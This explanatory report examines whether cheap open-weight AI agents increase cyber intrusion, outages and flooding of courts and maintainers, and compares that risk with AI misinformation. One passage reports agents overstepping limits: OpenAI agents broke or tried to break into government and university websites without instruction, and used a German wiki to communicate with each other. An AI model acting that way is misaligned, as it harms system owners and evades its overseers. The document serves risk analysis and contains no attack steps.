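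Attackers were already using closed models to get more work done before these cheap open-weight models came out. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes another campaign, in which hackers built a partly autonomous agent from Claude Code to do work that takes human operators hours or days at each stage. Anthropic attributed that campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so it doesn't show what one person can do alone.

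The table lists the cases that involve individuals or small groups, or might.

| Campaign | Harness or tool | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude Code | Claude (closed) |
| Online retailers, from July 2026 | Hermes, Strix and Cairn | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed); GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4.1 Flash (open-weight) |
| Extortion of seven organisations, reported August 2026 | Cursor, a coding tool | Unclear |
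| Attacks through print-management software, August 2026 | Unclear | A cheap open-weight model |
| More than 100 companies, from 25 September 2026 | Cairn with Claude Code | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash; possibly Claude as well |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

These cases can't show what share of attacks uses open-weight models, because no developer monitors private copies. Gambit and NorForge found the operators through servers and panels left open. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately and sets a password would be much less likely to appear in the table.

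### The attack on OpenCode

An intruder can also reach many victims by breaking into one company that holds something valuable for all of them. OpenCode is a popular AI coding tool, and its optional online service, Console, stores the access keys that customers use to pay for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the night of 16 October, somebody got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The company warned 1.4% of Console's users that the intruder might have their keys.

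Anyone who holds such a key can use the models at the owner's expense until the provider cancels it. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) cites customers who reported being charged for use that was not theirs. Most of the charges were a few hundred dollars, and one customer reported losing $1,700. OpenCode had said only that the keys "may have been exposed".

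The number of people affected is uncertain because the company had not said how many people use Console. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July. Most people can use OpenCode without Console, so taking 1.4% of that number would give the wrong estimate.

OpenCode called the breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection. Stolen keys would let someone collect a stronger model's answers for distillation at other people's expense. According to Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*, some sceptics thought the description was exaggerated and saw an ordinary break-in with no proven link to distillation.

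It is also uncertain what part AI agents played. On 18 October the co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to get into OpenCode's systems nonstop for 48 hours. Forlini describes the attacker as an autonomous AI model that a hacker had set loose. Two days of constant attempts could come from an agent, but also from a few people working in shifts or a simple program repeating the same attacks. OpenCode had not named an attacker or a model, so the case is poor evidence about open weights.

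The providers limited the damage fairly quickly. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they believed the intruder had, and OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and refund them. A stolen key, much like a hijacked AI server, gives an attacker free use of a model for as long as it works. At the Cairn campaign's estimated prices, $1,700 would pay for attempts on about 400 websites.

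## How agents can cause outages and flood systems

The operators who attacked online shops wanted card numbers and had nothing to gain from stopping the shops trading. Someone who wants to stop a service can overload it with traffic, break in and lock or destroy its data, or flood its staff with more text than they can read. Agents add little to traffic attacks, which depend mainly on hijacked devices. They help more with break-ins, and most with flooding, because they can write text at almost no cost. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an outage traced to an agent running on an open-weight model, but AI-written text has already worn out volunteers on software projects and added to the load on courts and tribunals.

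### Overloading a service with traffic

Overloading a website takes bandwidth, and individuals usually get it by hijacking other people's devices, as the makers of Mirai did. Botnets have grown since then. Yoachimik and Pacheco estimate in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that the Aisuru botnet had one to four million infected devices, and its attacks routinely exceeded one terabit per second. The record attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits per second. If two million devices shared that traffic equally, each would send about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can do.

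A language model cannot supply any of this bandwidth. An agent that composed every request itself would also be slower and more expensive than a simple program that repeats one request a million times.

Recent rises and falls in large attacks don't follow the progress of AI either. Cloudflare stopped 935 attacks above one terabit per second in the first half of 2026. The number rose 519% from the first quarter to the second, which implies about 130 attacks and then about 805. In the third quarter it fell by nearly 69%, to roughly 250, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested law enforcement as a possible reason. Open-weight models improved throughout those nine months. Meanwhile, attacks that stayed under ten minutes and one gigabit per second increased by 208%. Cloudflare stopped more than 8,200 attacks of all sizes an hour that quarter, or about 18 million in total.

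People without a botnet can rent one, so amateurs could buy this kind of outage before agents existed. Pogorelec (2026), in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity*, lists attack-for-hire services among the causes of the recent growth in DDoS attacks, along with botnets and residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home connections.

Agents may still help in smaller ways, for example by looking for devices to hijack or by adjusting an attack when defenders respond. As Pogorelec's title indicates, a service can also fail while its connection has spare capacity, and an attack of that kind depends more on knowing the target and less on bandwidth. In July the security company Netscout raised its protection capacity to 33 terabits per second. *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* (Kerner, 2026) linked the decision to botnets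 that AI coordinates, though even a well-coordinated botnet needs hijacked devices. Netscout sells this protection, so the description calls for some caution.

### Breaking in, then locking or destroying data

An intruder can stop a service from inside with much less traffic. In February 2024, criminals got into Change Healthcare, an American company that handles payments between pharmacies, hospitals and insurers, through a remote-access page that asked only for a password. They encrypted its systems, and many pharmacies and hospitals had trouble processing claims for weeks, even though the company paid a $22 million ransom. Encrypting the systems was easy because ransomware groups rent out finished programs. The attackers also needed access to a company that many others depended on, and enough skilled work to move through its network before anyone stopped them.

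The tests and the shop campaigns showed that agents can do much of that work against weakly defended networks. Agents can also write the ransomware. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal based in Britain, who seemed unable to build the difficult parts alone, had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. That month the security company ESET discovered PromptLock, a program that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to write its attack code while it ran. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and had no known victims. PromptLock shows that ransomware can run on an open-weight model, but it doesn't show that criminals gain much by building it that way.

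Extortion requires more reliability than vandalism. A ransomware operator has to be able to restore the files, or victims will learn that paying is pointless. The operator also has to collect the money without getting caught.

In a campaign that Gambit Security uncovered, agents damaged a bicycle retailer's database. This may be the closest known case to an outage caused by an open-weight agent, but the campaign's operator also used Claude, and it is unclear which model did the damage or whether the shop had to stop trading.

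A better-documented break-in involved closed models and caused no known outage. In July 2026 an agent in an OpenAI security test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

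The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that such outages are rare. Customers would notice a large outage within minutes, but its cause could stay secret, because victims seldom learn which model an intruder used and developers have no record of how private copies are used. Older methods of attack also still work. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes two incidents in Germany in which saboteurs physically attacked the electricity supply.

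### Why a small excess becomes a long queue

Flooding uses up the time of the people who must read what arrives. The effort of writing used to limit how much people sent, and agents remove most of that effort.

Suppose a city has a team that can review 50 reports of dangerous buildings a day. It normally receives 40. One month it starts to receive 60, so ten more reports are left over every evening. After 30 working days the backlog is 300, and a new report waits six days for its turn. If *a* reports arrive each day and the team can review *c*, then after *t* days

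backlog = (*a* − *c*) × *t*

and the wait for a new report is the backlog divided by *c*. As long as *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog keeps growing, however small the difference. It stops only if people send fewer reports, the city hires more staff or the team throws some reports away.

At 500 reports a day, the backlog grows by 450 a day. After 30 working days it reaches 13,500, and a new report waits 270 working days. That is more than a year, by which time a warning about a cracked balcony would be of little use.

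Delays start before the team reaches its limit, because reports don't arrive evenly and some take much longer than others. The simplest standard model of a queue treats the team as a single reviewer. If the team can handle *c* reports a day and *a* arrive, a report takes 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*) days on average from arrival to decision. For a team that can handle 50 a day, that is a tenth of a day when 40 arrive and a whole day when 49 arrive, so a rise of less than a quarter in reports makes the average time ten times as long.

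Suppose 40 of the 500 daily reports are honest and 460 are junk. A filter can reject junk before anyone reads it, but making the filter stricter to catch more junk also makes it reject more honest reports by mistake.

| Filter | Junk let through | Honest reports let through | Honest reports rejected | Honest reports the team can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Loose: stops 90% of junk and 10% of honest reports | 46 | 36 | 4 | 22 |
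| Strict: stops 97% of junk and 25% of honest reports | 14 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The last column assumes that the team picks reports at random when it can't read them all. The strict filter is clearly the best choice for the city, because the team reads 30 honest reports a day instead of four. But it also rejects ten reports of real dangers every day, and somebody has to read any appeals. The filter may also soon let too much through. If the junk doubles to 920 reports a day, about 58 reports a day get past it, and the backlog starts growing again.

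Doubling the number of junk reports costs the sender very little. At the price RAND cited, half a cent per thousand tokens, 460 reports of 750 words would cost about $2.30. A small open-weight model on a laptop can write a plausible complaint, but a closed model would seldom have a reason to refuse to write one. Open weights therefore matter less for flooding than for intrusion, although no company can cut off a sender who runs the model privately.

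### Fake comments and AI-written bug reports

In 2017, years before AI agents built on open-weight models were available, a student flooded a US government agency with fake comments. The Federal Communications Commission had asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted about 7.7 million of them with automated software and made-up identities, according to The Daily Beast. One person reading a comment a minute for eight hours a day would need about 44 years to read them all. Another 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies.

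Despite the flood of comments, the commission voted for the repeal that December. An agency can sort comments by computer and answer the main arguments together. This is harder for a benefits office or a court, which has to decide each submission separately. Investigators also rely on repeated wording as a clue, since simple software tends to reuse the same phrases, but a language model can write every comment differently.

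Bug reports also need individual answers. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, maintained by a small team that Daniel Stenberg leads. Its code runs in about thirty billion places, according to *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The project used to offer a bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting a real vulnerability. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

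LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies. A form that asked people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. The project banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

The junk then largely disappeared, but the workload increased. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Almost all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day by late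 May, four to five times the rate of 2024. The payments ended at about the same time as the models improved, so it is hard to say which change got rid of the junk.

Even one report a day is a lot of work, because the reports are long and technical. For each real flaw, the team has to write a fix, work out which versions it affects and publish a warning. Security reports also took up the time for reviewing other people's proposed changes, and in June Stenberg (2026) apologised on the project's mailing list for not having accepted more of those changes. A filter against AI-written text would not have solved the problem, because it would have thrown out reports of real vulnerabilities.

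In July curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support. Stenberg (2026) recounted in *What the bliss taught us* that no emergency arose and the maintainers felt better almost at once. They feared a surge of reports when they reopened, but only seven came in the first week, according to Stenberg's (2026) weekly update of 8 August. One of the seven described a real flaw, which was minor. People who find bugs in passing apparently hadn't saved them up for August, though somebody flooding curl on purpose could have.

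The maintainers invited the next large batch of reports. In November an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, more than a month's worth at the rate of late May. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and three reports that weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Most of the findings were useful, but sorting them still took people days, and eleven of the bugs remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

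### Courts and tribunals

Courts can't close for a month, and they usually have to consider what people file. In Florida, a disbarred lawyer filed more than 70 documents in one case from April 2025, many of them AI-generated. In November 2026, an appeals court ordered the clerk to reject any further filings unless a lawyer in good standing signs them (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Seventy documents in 19 months is fewer than four a month, but that can still be a heavy burden because court staff have to process each filing and the other side may have to answer it. Filtering also has a drawback, because the disbarred lawyer can no longer raise even a valid point without hiring a lawyer.

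Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's highest court gave a similar warning in October and also connected AI with problems of access to justice, according to *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026).

Federal court records show a broader rise in people suing without a lawyer in the United States. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years. People without a lawyer brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards, and the average number of such cases rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter. Their share was almost flat before the release and then climbed by about three percentage points a year, which fits the gradual spread of a new tool. But the study shows only that the rise coincided with ChatGPT's release, and it could not observe who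 used AI.

Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints. After subtracting the rate in older complaints, about 14% of those written without a court form since ChatGPT's release showed such signs. Complaints with these signs cited more legal sources than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Many came from people who did not appear elsewhere in the sample, so a few repeat filers don't explain the increase. Total federal civil cases rose by only 2.9%, because lawyers filed slightly fewer. "Flood" is therefore too strong a word for these courts, although cases without lawyers may take more of a judge's time.

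Filtering such documents automatically would be risky because the number a court rejected could depend heavily on the detector's settings. A Stanford team found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints as its settings changed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

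The increase is much larger at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that handles disputes between workers and employers. It used to deal with about 30,000 matters in a typical year, according to the Australian Computer Society. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports that it received 44,039 in the first ten months of the financial year, to the end of April 2026. That was only 36 fewer than in the whole of the previous financial year, which had set the record. The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 by the end of June. If the tribunal could complete only as many matters as it had received the year before, its backlog would grow by roughly 9,000 to 10,000.

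Hatcher linked the rise to the release of ChatGPT, according to QLS Proctor (2026), a magazine for Queensland lawyers. The Fair Work Commission is more cautious, listing AI alongside budget constraints, major cases and more applicants without lawyers. It says early research indicates that a significant proportion of applicants use AI. Some of the new claims have no chance of success, but others presumably come from workers with a real grievance who would once have found the forms too difficult. A government bill introduced in June could affect both groups. It would let the tribunal decide some matters without a hearing and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims, according to *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026).

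### Flooding by accident

Most of the people behind these floods did not want to disrupt anything. The student in California meant to distort the count, but the people who wrote to curl wanted a reward or a safer program, and the workers in Australia wanted compensation. Careless senders may stop when the reward ends or somebody explains the rules, while hostile ones will look for a way around each new filter. The queue grows at the same rate in both cases, so an overloaded office may not be able to tell which kind of sender it faces.

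Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, cause a similar problem by generating heavy traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that the bandwidth it used for images and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and spring 2025. Much of the increase came from programs collecting pictures to train AI models, according to its account in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000.

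Crawlers use more of the Wikimedia Foundation's computing resources per page than human readers do. People mostly read popular pages, and the foundation keeps temporary copies of these around the world. Crawlers also request rarely visited pages, which its main data centres have to deliver. Bots account for 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve, according to the foundation's slides. Bot traffic leaves less spare capacity for a sudden rush of readers, such as the one in May 2025 when Pope Leo XIV was announced. Crawlers are mostly simple programs, and companies run many of the largest ones, so they are weak evidence about what individuals with agents can do, but they show that ordinary data collection can strain a major website.

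Agents can also cause trouble that their users never asked for. In September 2026, according to Machine, researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the wiki to communicate. The New York Times then reported at least four more incidents that year in which OpenAI's agents broke or tried to break into government and university websites without being told to. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), the prompts were for simple data retrieval. These were closed models, which OpenAI could change or stop. If an agent on a privately run open-weight model did the same, only its owner could switch it off, and the owner might not know about the problem.

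## How this risk differs from AI-generated misinformation

People have warned about the misuse of language models since 2019, and at first they mostly feared that cheaply generated false text would mislead voters. The large effects they expected on elections have not appeared, which is a good reason to examine warnings about agents closely. But the two risks work differently, because misinformation has to change people's minds, while an intrusion often needs only a machine to respond.

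### From GPT-2 to the 2024 elections

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page of fairly coherent prose, though good results usually took a few tries and it sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and automate spam and phishing, which tricks people with messages that seem to come from someone they trust.

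OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full weights in November, so that it could look for misuse after each step. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, several other researchers reproduced the model in whole or in part that year, and one announced plans to publish a copy against OpenAI's wishes. By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release in MIT Technology Review but questioned whether it deserved so much fanfare.

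The fear of AI-generated misinformation returned after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, shortly before a run of elections in which nearly half of the world's people could vote. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Simon and Altay argued that AI mattered much less in 2024 than older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

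### Why more false content had little effect

Two years earlier, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that such fears were overblown because the internet already contained far more false stories than anyone reads. The average user sees very few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seeks out most of the rest. Someone who wants to read that an election was stolen can already find that story, so writing a thousand more versions meets no new demand.

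Better fakes don't help much either if few people see them. AI can also improve reliable news, which people read far more often. Simon and colleagues cited an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for the harm to outweigh the benefit. They were also sceptical about messages tailored to each reader, because a propagandist's main difficulty is reaching people, not writing to them. They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, so the argument may not hold elsewhere.

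Persuasion is hard even when people do see a message. Simon and Altay describe an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an estimated average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the ads barely affected them.

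Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, and Republicans lost heavily. The Democrat James Talarico was one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people), according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas. These results are weaker evidence than the field experiments because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads.

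AI-generated misinformation could do harm besides changing votes. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worry voters will also start to doubt real recordings. A politician could then dismiss a genuine video as a fake. This harm would be even harder to measure than an effect on votes.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can respond to each objection a person raises. The largest study of this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

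The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the experiment. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point, which supports the earlier scepticism about personalised propaganda.

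The study also showed that a chatbot can be persuasive without a large closed model. The researchers trained a second program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be the most persuasive. With its help, the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with few resources could therefore run a persuasive chatbot that no developer can switch off. But greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

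Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. AI's advantage came largely from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

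Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Part of the AI's effect clearly lasted, but its importance for an election depends on how many people have such conversations. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose all of them had a conversation as persuasive as those in the experiment, and every chatbot argued for the same side. The average shift across all adults would be

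0.08 × 12.9 ≈ 1.0 point immediately, and 0.08 × 1.9 ≈ 0.15 points some months later.

Chatbots that people consult by choice probably had a smaller effect, because people mostly ask them for facts and different chatbots don't all support one side. A campaign could also use AI to message people who never open a chatbot, but many would ignore the messages, whereas the researchers paid their participants to take part. A one-point shift on this scale also doesn't mean a shift of one percentage point in the vote. Even so, a small shift can decide a very close election.

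### The two risks step by step

| | Misinformation | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker produces | Text, images, recordings or conversations | Commands and exploits |
| What must happen next | People have to see it, believe it and act on it | A machine has to accept a command |
| How the attacker learns whether it worked | Likes and shares show attention; only careful surveys show belief | The machine's response, often within seconds |
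| How quickly harm shows | Over weeks or years, if at all | Within minutes for an outage; sometimes after months for theft |
| Who can repair it | Fact-checkers can correct claims, but each person decides what to believe | The system's owner and the software's maker |

A vulnerable server runs an exploit no matter who sends it, whereas a committed voter may reject a good argument because of its source. An attacker can also make money from a single breach, while a propagandist has to persuade thousands of people as rival campaigns push them the other way, because one changed vote almost never decides an election.

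Agents benefit from clear feedback. An agent that tries a password either gets in or sees an error message and can try something else, as agents did in the Cairn campaign against online shops. A propagandist can retry too, but the 754 ads per voter suggest that repetition may achieve little.

Propagandists do get some feedback online. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI-run accounts to test millions of small variations of a message and spread whichever get the best response. These tests would quickly show what people click on or share, but not what they believe, since many people share a post because it is funny or makes them angry.

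Measuring belief takes many more people. To detect a difference of *δ* between a group that saw a message and one that did not, a standard rule of thumb requires about

*n* = 16 × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

people in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If *σ* is 30 points, detecting the 1.9-point effect that remained after several months takes about 4,000 people in each group. Detecting a change of one percentage point in an evenly split vote takes about 40,000. An intruder can often learn whether an exploit works from a single attempt.

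Attackers can also misjudge whether an attack on a machine worked. Symantec's decoy fooled the people who tried to hijack it, and agents sometimes report false successes. The contrast in feedback between attacks on machines and misinformation is therefore strong but not absolute.

The two kinds of damage also differ in how they can be repaired. The owner of a hacked shop can fix the flaw, remove the intruder's programs and restore damaged data from a backup, though nobody can take back stolen records. Fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs, but Simon and Altay report that these corrections have a negligible influence on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Misinformation is the easier problem in one respect, because persuasion tends to fade on its own, while a backdoor stays until somebody finds it.

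### Counting breaches and measuring beliefs

Investigators can count the compromised companies, stolen cards and hours without service that result from hacks and outages, but with influence campaigns they can usually count only what the operators produced. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 of their invented stories in news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, so the deception worked, but it is still unknown how many readers saw them or whether any changed their minds.

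Even a large audience can be a misleading measure of a misinformation campaign's influence. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. To show an effect, researchers would have had to separate the campaign's influence from that of everything else those users read, and from the views that led them to follow such accounts.

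A lack of evidence means different things for agent attacks and for misinformation. If nobody reports a week-long national outage, there almost certainly wasn't one. If a study finds no effect on belief, a small effect may still exist, although the largest experiments make big ones unlikely. Breach counts are also unreliable, because victims keep quiet and better detection could raise the number of reported break-ins. But a confirmed break-in is itself a harm, whereas a false story is at most an attempt to cause one.

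### Phishing, floods and AI swarms

Phishing blurs the distinction between deceiving people and attacking machines. Many intrusions begin when somebody deceives an employee, as in the attack on Ukraine's power grid. The employee has to believe something false only long enough to open an attachment or type a password. Persuasion is less useful in elections because its effects fade, but that hardly matters in phishing. The attacker also finds out at once whether the deception worked, can write to thousands of people, and may need to fool only one.

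In the closest experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give, but a fraudster needs only the first payment. The experiment does not show how well AI would do at fraud, because giving a stranger a password is riskier than giving part of a small bonus to a famous charity.

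Persuasion experiments may therefore be more relevant to intrusions than to elections. But persuading someone is only one way to break in. The agents in the shop campaigns attacked websites directly, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox needed a person only to open a web page.

Flooding resembles propaganda more closely, since both use large amounts of cheap text. The student who sent millions of fake comments to a US agency was arguably doing both. But a flood can work even if nobody believes it. Simon and Altay doubt that AI can drown out reliable news, because most people get their news from a few sources they trust and can ignore the rest. A court or benefits office cannot simply ignore what strangers send it, so a flood can use up its staff's limited attention.

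The most detailed warning about AI and influence concerns swarms of coordinated AI-run accounts. Schroeder and 21 co-authors, who published it in *Science* in 2026, define a swarm as a group of accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. A swarm could influence people by making a fringe opinion look popular, because people often adjust their views to what others seem to think. The older Russian campaign depended on human staff, who could not have tested and revised messages as fast as a swarm could.

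A swarm works much like the harness in the Cairn campaign, with many agents sharing information and retrying. There is less evidence that this approach works on voters. The *Science* article presents an argument without experimental results, and Schroeder and colleagues describe its paths to harm as conditional. A swarm also has to act through social media accounts, which platform companies can ban even if they don't control the model. They may be slow to do so, however, when fake users make a platform look busier.

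Two of the feared uses need little or no persuasion of the public. Swarms could harass a journalist or election official with thousands of different messages until the person withdraws from public life, which is closer to flooding than to propaganda. Propagandists can also write for machines. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI developers' crawlers would collect them as training data. If this works, it changes chatbots' answers first, and people's opinions change only if they ask a chatbot about the subject and believe its answer.

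### Whether the earlier forecasts discredit warnings about agents

Warnings about AI agents resemble earlier warnings about AI-generated misinformation. In both cases, people predicted serious harm based on what a model could do, and they overestimated the harm from misinformation. That is a reason to be careful about predicting widespread disruption from test scores alone.

However, the forecasts about elections went wrong because the cost of writing had not been the main obstacle for propagandists. AI made false text much cheaper, but they already had plenty of it and struggled to get the public's attention. Skilled labour for intrusions, by contrast, was scarce. Agents can supply some of it, though they do little about other obstacles, such as the risk of prison. The sceptics did not claim that their argument covered crime, and Simon and colleagues said exaggerated fears about misinformation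 could overshadow problems such as identity theft and scams.

OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in the nine months after it announced GPT-2, but that was a poor guide to what later models would do. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters. OpenAI expected easily generated text to fill social media and inboxes. Six years later, such text was also wearing out the volunteers who read curl's bug reports.

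## Whether cheap attacks add up to widespread disruption

An AI agent can break into an online shop for about $50, but most people would not notice if criminals hacked a few thousand more shops. Disruption becomes widespread only when attackers stop services that many people depend on, such as hospitals, payments or electricity. Open-weight models make more break-in attempts affordable, but it is much less certain that they lead to more attacks that stop such services. The first three months after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights did not settle the question.

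### Four factors

The expected number of serious disruptions in a year is roughly

willing actors × attempts by each × success rate × share of successes that disrupt something important

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the factors combine.

| | Willing actors | Attempts by each | Success rate | Share that disrupts something important | Disruptions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
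| Without agents | 1,000 | 5 | 4% | 1 in 500 | 0.4 |
| Agents make 100 times as many attempts | 1,000 | 500 | 4% | 1 in 500 | 40 |
| The same, but defenders halve the success rate | 1,000 | 500 | 2% | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| The extra attempts only hit small targets | 1,000 | 500 | 4% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 |

A hundredfold rise in attempts can therefore produce a hundred times as many serious disruptions or none at all, depending on what the extra attempts hit. The Cairn campaign looks most like the last row, since none of its 100 or so breaches is known to have stopped anything important. Even with no cases in 100, the true share of breaches that cause serious disruption could be as high as about 3%. The people behind that campaign seemed to want access to payments, and the share would probably be higher for attackers who wanted to cause an outage.

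Open weights affect the number of willing actors mainly by reducing the money and skill they need. jyn estimated that $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware could run GLM-5.3-Flash at home, far less than a server for the largest models costs. But a cheap model doesn't give anyone a motive to attack a hospital. *The Cipher Brief's fighting the wrong enemy aka the stalemate in cybersecurity*, an undated essay, dismisses the idea that terrorists or other non-state groups will launch massive, damaging cyberattacks, and calls states the most dangerous opponents. Agents weaken this view if such groups have held back for lack of skill, but not if the groups prefer bombs or if criminals prefer victims who stay in business and can pay.

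Open-weight agents probably reduce attackers' fear of arrest only a little. Someone who runs a private copy of a model leaves no record with its developer, but the police can still trace payments, servers and stolen goods. Novices may also be easier to catch than professionals.

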